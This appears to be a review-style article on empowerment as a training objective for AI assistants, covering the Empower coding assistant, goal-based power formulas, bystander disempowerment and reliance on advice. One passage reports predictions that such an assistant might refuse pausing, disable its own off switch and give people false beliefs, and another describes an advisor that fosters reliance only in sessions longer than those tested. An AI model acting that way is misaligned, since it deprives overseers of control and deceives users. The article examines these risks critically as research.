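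| Token | Probability | Probability of the continuation so far | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.648 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.194 | 2.36 |

The fourth token takes the total over the threshold, so the assistant learns to stop after the third and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Empower isn't reinforcement learning, because the assistant never gets a score for a conversation. Empower also needs no users, ratings or test results. In the experiments, a language model even wrote the programs that stood in for human work.

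The link to empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next token gives about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

$$I(\text{next token}; \text{future text}) \le H(\text{next token})$$

If a model can already predict the token, $H$ is low, and typing it gives the programmer little influence over what follows. The assistant can therefore type it without taking much influence away.

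Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with language models playing the programmer. The table shows the percentage of 554 competitive-programming problems that each pair solved, next to the best result with any alternative assistant.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
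| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every row, though its two-point lead in the fifth could easily be due to chance. It also came first when Ellis and colleagues reduced the credit for each correct program according to how much text the programmer had to read and write. Their headline figure is an average improvement of 192% over assistants trained to imitate the programmer's next tokens, but their tables give averages of roughly 90% to 120%.

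The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage over longer suggestions. The simulated programmer couldn't change earlier code, so any mistake it accepted stayed in the program, whereas a person could delete it. No comparison had the simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any assistant helped.

### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people. Each worked on one of two small programming problems for up to 25 minutes without help, then attempted the same problem again with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

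| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18, or 78%, said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more ($p = 0.015$, one-sided). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, though that result could be due to chance.

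The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. They also had about a third as much suggested text to read. People seem to have preferred an assistant that did less for them and interrupted them less, which is good evidence that Empower reduces the effort of working with an assistant.

The study is weaker evidence about control. An assistant that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions might have done as well, but the study didn't include one. Participants had spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before using either assistant, so they had probably already made the main decisions. The questionnaire had no questions about how much control they felt, whether they understood the code better, or whether the code felt like their own work.

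### Predictable doesn't mean unimportant

The inequality rules out much influence for a predictable token, but it doesn't imply that an unpredictable one has much. Variable names, for example, are often hard to predict, yet few programmers would mind if the assistant chose them.

The threshold also applies to the whole continuation, so small uncertainties add up. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 1-bit threshold stops the assistant after six tokens, even if none of them involves a decision.

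The threshold in the study with people raises a larger doubt, because it let the assistant go well beyond the obvious. In the simulations the threshold was 0.32, so a continuation had to be about 80% likely. Participants in a pilot tended to prefer a threshold of 4, which allows any continuation with more than a 1 in 16 chance. With that threshold, the assistant in the worked example would also learn to write the fourth token, which Empower should leave to the programmer.

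Predictability also depends on what most people would write. Suppose 95% of grant applications in a field use the same kind of control group. An assistant trained this way would fill it in, which suits most applicants but makes the decision for the few who needed another design. The other applicants may have lost no influence, but the interview panel will ask about the control group. An applicant who left that paragraph to the assistant may be unable to explain it, even if they kept control of every unusual choice.

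The original definition of empowerment had a partial safeguard. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes it as how far an agent can reliably *and perceptibly* influence the world. A choice between two study designs doesn't increase a researcher's empowerment if they can't tell the designs apart, so helping them see the difference would. Empower measures the text instead of what the user perceives in it, which removes this small incentive to explain. Neither version accounts for authorship, since a person can have many options without writing any of the sentences.

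### Measuring power by goals

Even a perfect measure of influence can fail to show whether people get what they want. Suppose an assistant secretly swaps the functions of four buttons. Each button still produces a different result, so empowerment stays at 2 bits, but anyone who presses the usual button gets the wrong result. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) discusses this problem, which earlier researchers had illustrated with scrambled keyboard controls.

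*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from goals instead. Its assistant considers many goals a person might have, without trying to find out what the person wants, and uses a model of human behaviour to predict how someone with each goal would act. The capability $C_{h,g}$ is the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$, discounted for delay. If the model predicts that people will press the old buttons, swapping the buttons lowers every capability.

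Heitzig and Potham derive most of their formulas from lists of desirable properties. For an individual, a goal the person can't reach should add nothing, and reliable options should count for more than unreliable ones. With some further conditions, this leads to

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. A person who can definitely reach either of two goals has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Someone with four goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever one they choose has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

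To combine people, they require that everyone counts in the same way, that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The result is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

in which a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the weakest. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total falls to 0.68. At higher values the protection becomes very strong. With $\xi = 5$, taking one person's last bit of power is never justified by any gain to 31 others who have 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it as a form of minimal individual rights.

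The complete objective adds up power over time and across uncertain futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\lambda P(s_u)}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later moments, $\lambda$ penalises uneven power over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. The assistant favours actions that lead to a higher $L$ but doesn't always choose the one that leads to the highest. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because their measure surely misses some aspects of power, and maximising it fully could damage those aspects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes the same danger.

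### Menus, confirmations and an off switch

The objective gives one answer to the complaint that more options can be a burden. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of $k$ items and makes more mistakes as it gets longer. If $\beta$ measures how accurately they choose, the best length is about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six items:

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the intended item | Power (bits) |
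|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

An assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items to the menu. But the formula counts only mistakes, not the time it takes to read the menu, and a menu from which people get the wrong item 40% of the time does not seem ideal. The best menu would be shorter for a user who finds choosing tiring.

In another example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the assistant asks for confirmation once before it acts. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person couldn't reach the goal at all. Heitzig and Potham also predict that the assistant would make binding commitments about its future behaviour, which would help people plan, and would generally follow social norms.

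Some other predictions are less welcome. The assistant would usually allow people to pause it, but not if it expected them to pause it too often or if they depended on it too heavily. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs made their goals easier to reach. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it raises total human power. A user who values an accurate picture of the world would probably still object to being given false beliefs.

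All these predictions come from small mathematical models or informal argument. Heitzig and Potham leave tests with larger models and real people to later work.

### Whose empowerment?

An assistant that gives one person more control can take control away from someone else. If it lets the lead researcher rearrange a joint grant application at will, a co-applicant's edits may rarely last.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a small grid world where an assistant moves boxes for a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. They count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions have less influence on the future than they would with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four versions of the assistant with different abilities.

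An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. In some layouts it stopped on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it was no better for the bystander, whom it disempowered in 49% to 96% of layouts. The gap was widest when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-inferring assistant then disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowering one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment calculation was already based on the bystander moving at random, so the empowering assistant gained little by freezing them.

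Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Some loss is probably unavoidable, and the developer has to decide how much of it the user should bear. Yang and colleagues weight both people equally, while Heitzig and Potham's formula favours whoever has less power.

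### Closing options and handing over decisions

Many worthwhile goals reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. Submitting a grant application is a smaller case. The researcher can change almost nothing after the deadline, so an assistant rewarded only for keeping options open would keep suggesting revisions. Du and colleagues' copilot did much the same when it hovered instead of landing. Their remedy was to keep the empowerment term small and combine it with a reward for landing. An assistant trained with an empowerment reward therefore still needs the product score.

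A user may want the assistant to make the decisions. Potential empowerment allows for this, because someone who can take a decision back still has that option even if they never use it. Effective empowerment counts only the influence a person exercises, so an assistant trained on it could keep returning choices to a user who had sensibly delegated them.

Being free to take a decision back may not be enough, however. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone. In Oberman's model, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, $\varepsilon$, changes with each exchange:

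$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + c\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $c$ is how much a message encourages reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $c = 0.1$ and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 65% of the time after ten exchanges. If $\delta$ is also 0.1, that share levels off at 50%. Oberman proves that as $\varepsilon$ rises, the result a person can guarantee for themselves, whatever the advisor recommends, never improves and can get worse.

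This matters most if the advisor's reward is approval. In one of Oberman's examples, such an advisor following its best strategy never encourages reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does in sixteen-round sessions, so a developer who tested only the shorter sessions would miss the problem. Real approval ratings may also be a poor safeguard, because Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations with more potential to disempower the user.

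Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as the grant applicant does when answering the assistant's questions. It also measures what a person can guarantee even if the advice is the worst possible. Someone with a trustworthy assistant might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee to save time, as most drivers do.

Heitzig and Potham's objective has a related gap, because it counts what people can achieve *with* the assistant's help. A researcher who can no longer write an application alone still scores highly as long as the assistant is available. They suggest making the assistant plan as though it might at any time start acting at random, or even to reduce people's power. It would then favour preserving the researcher's ability to write an application alone, even in weeks when the researcher would much rather be given the draft.
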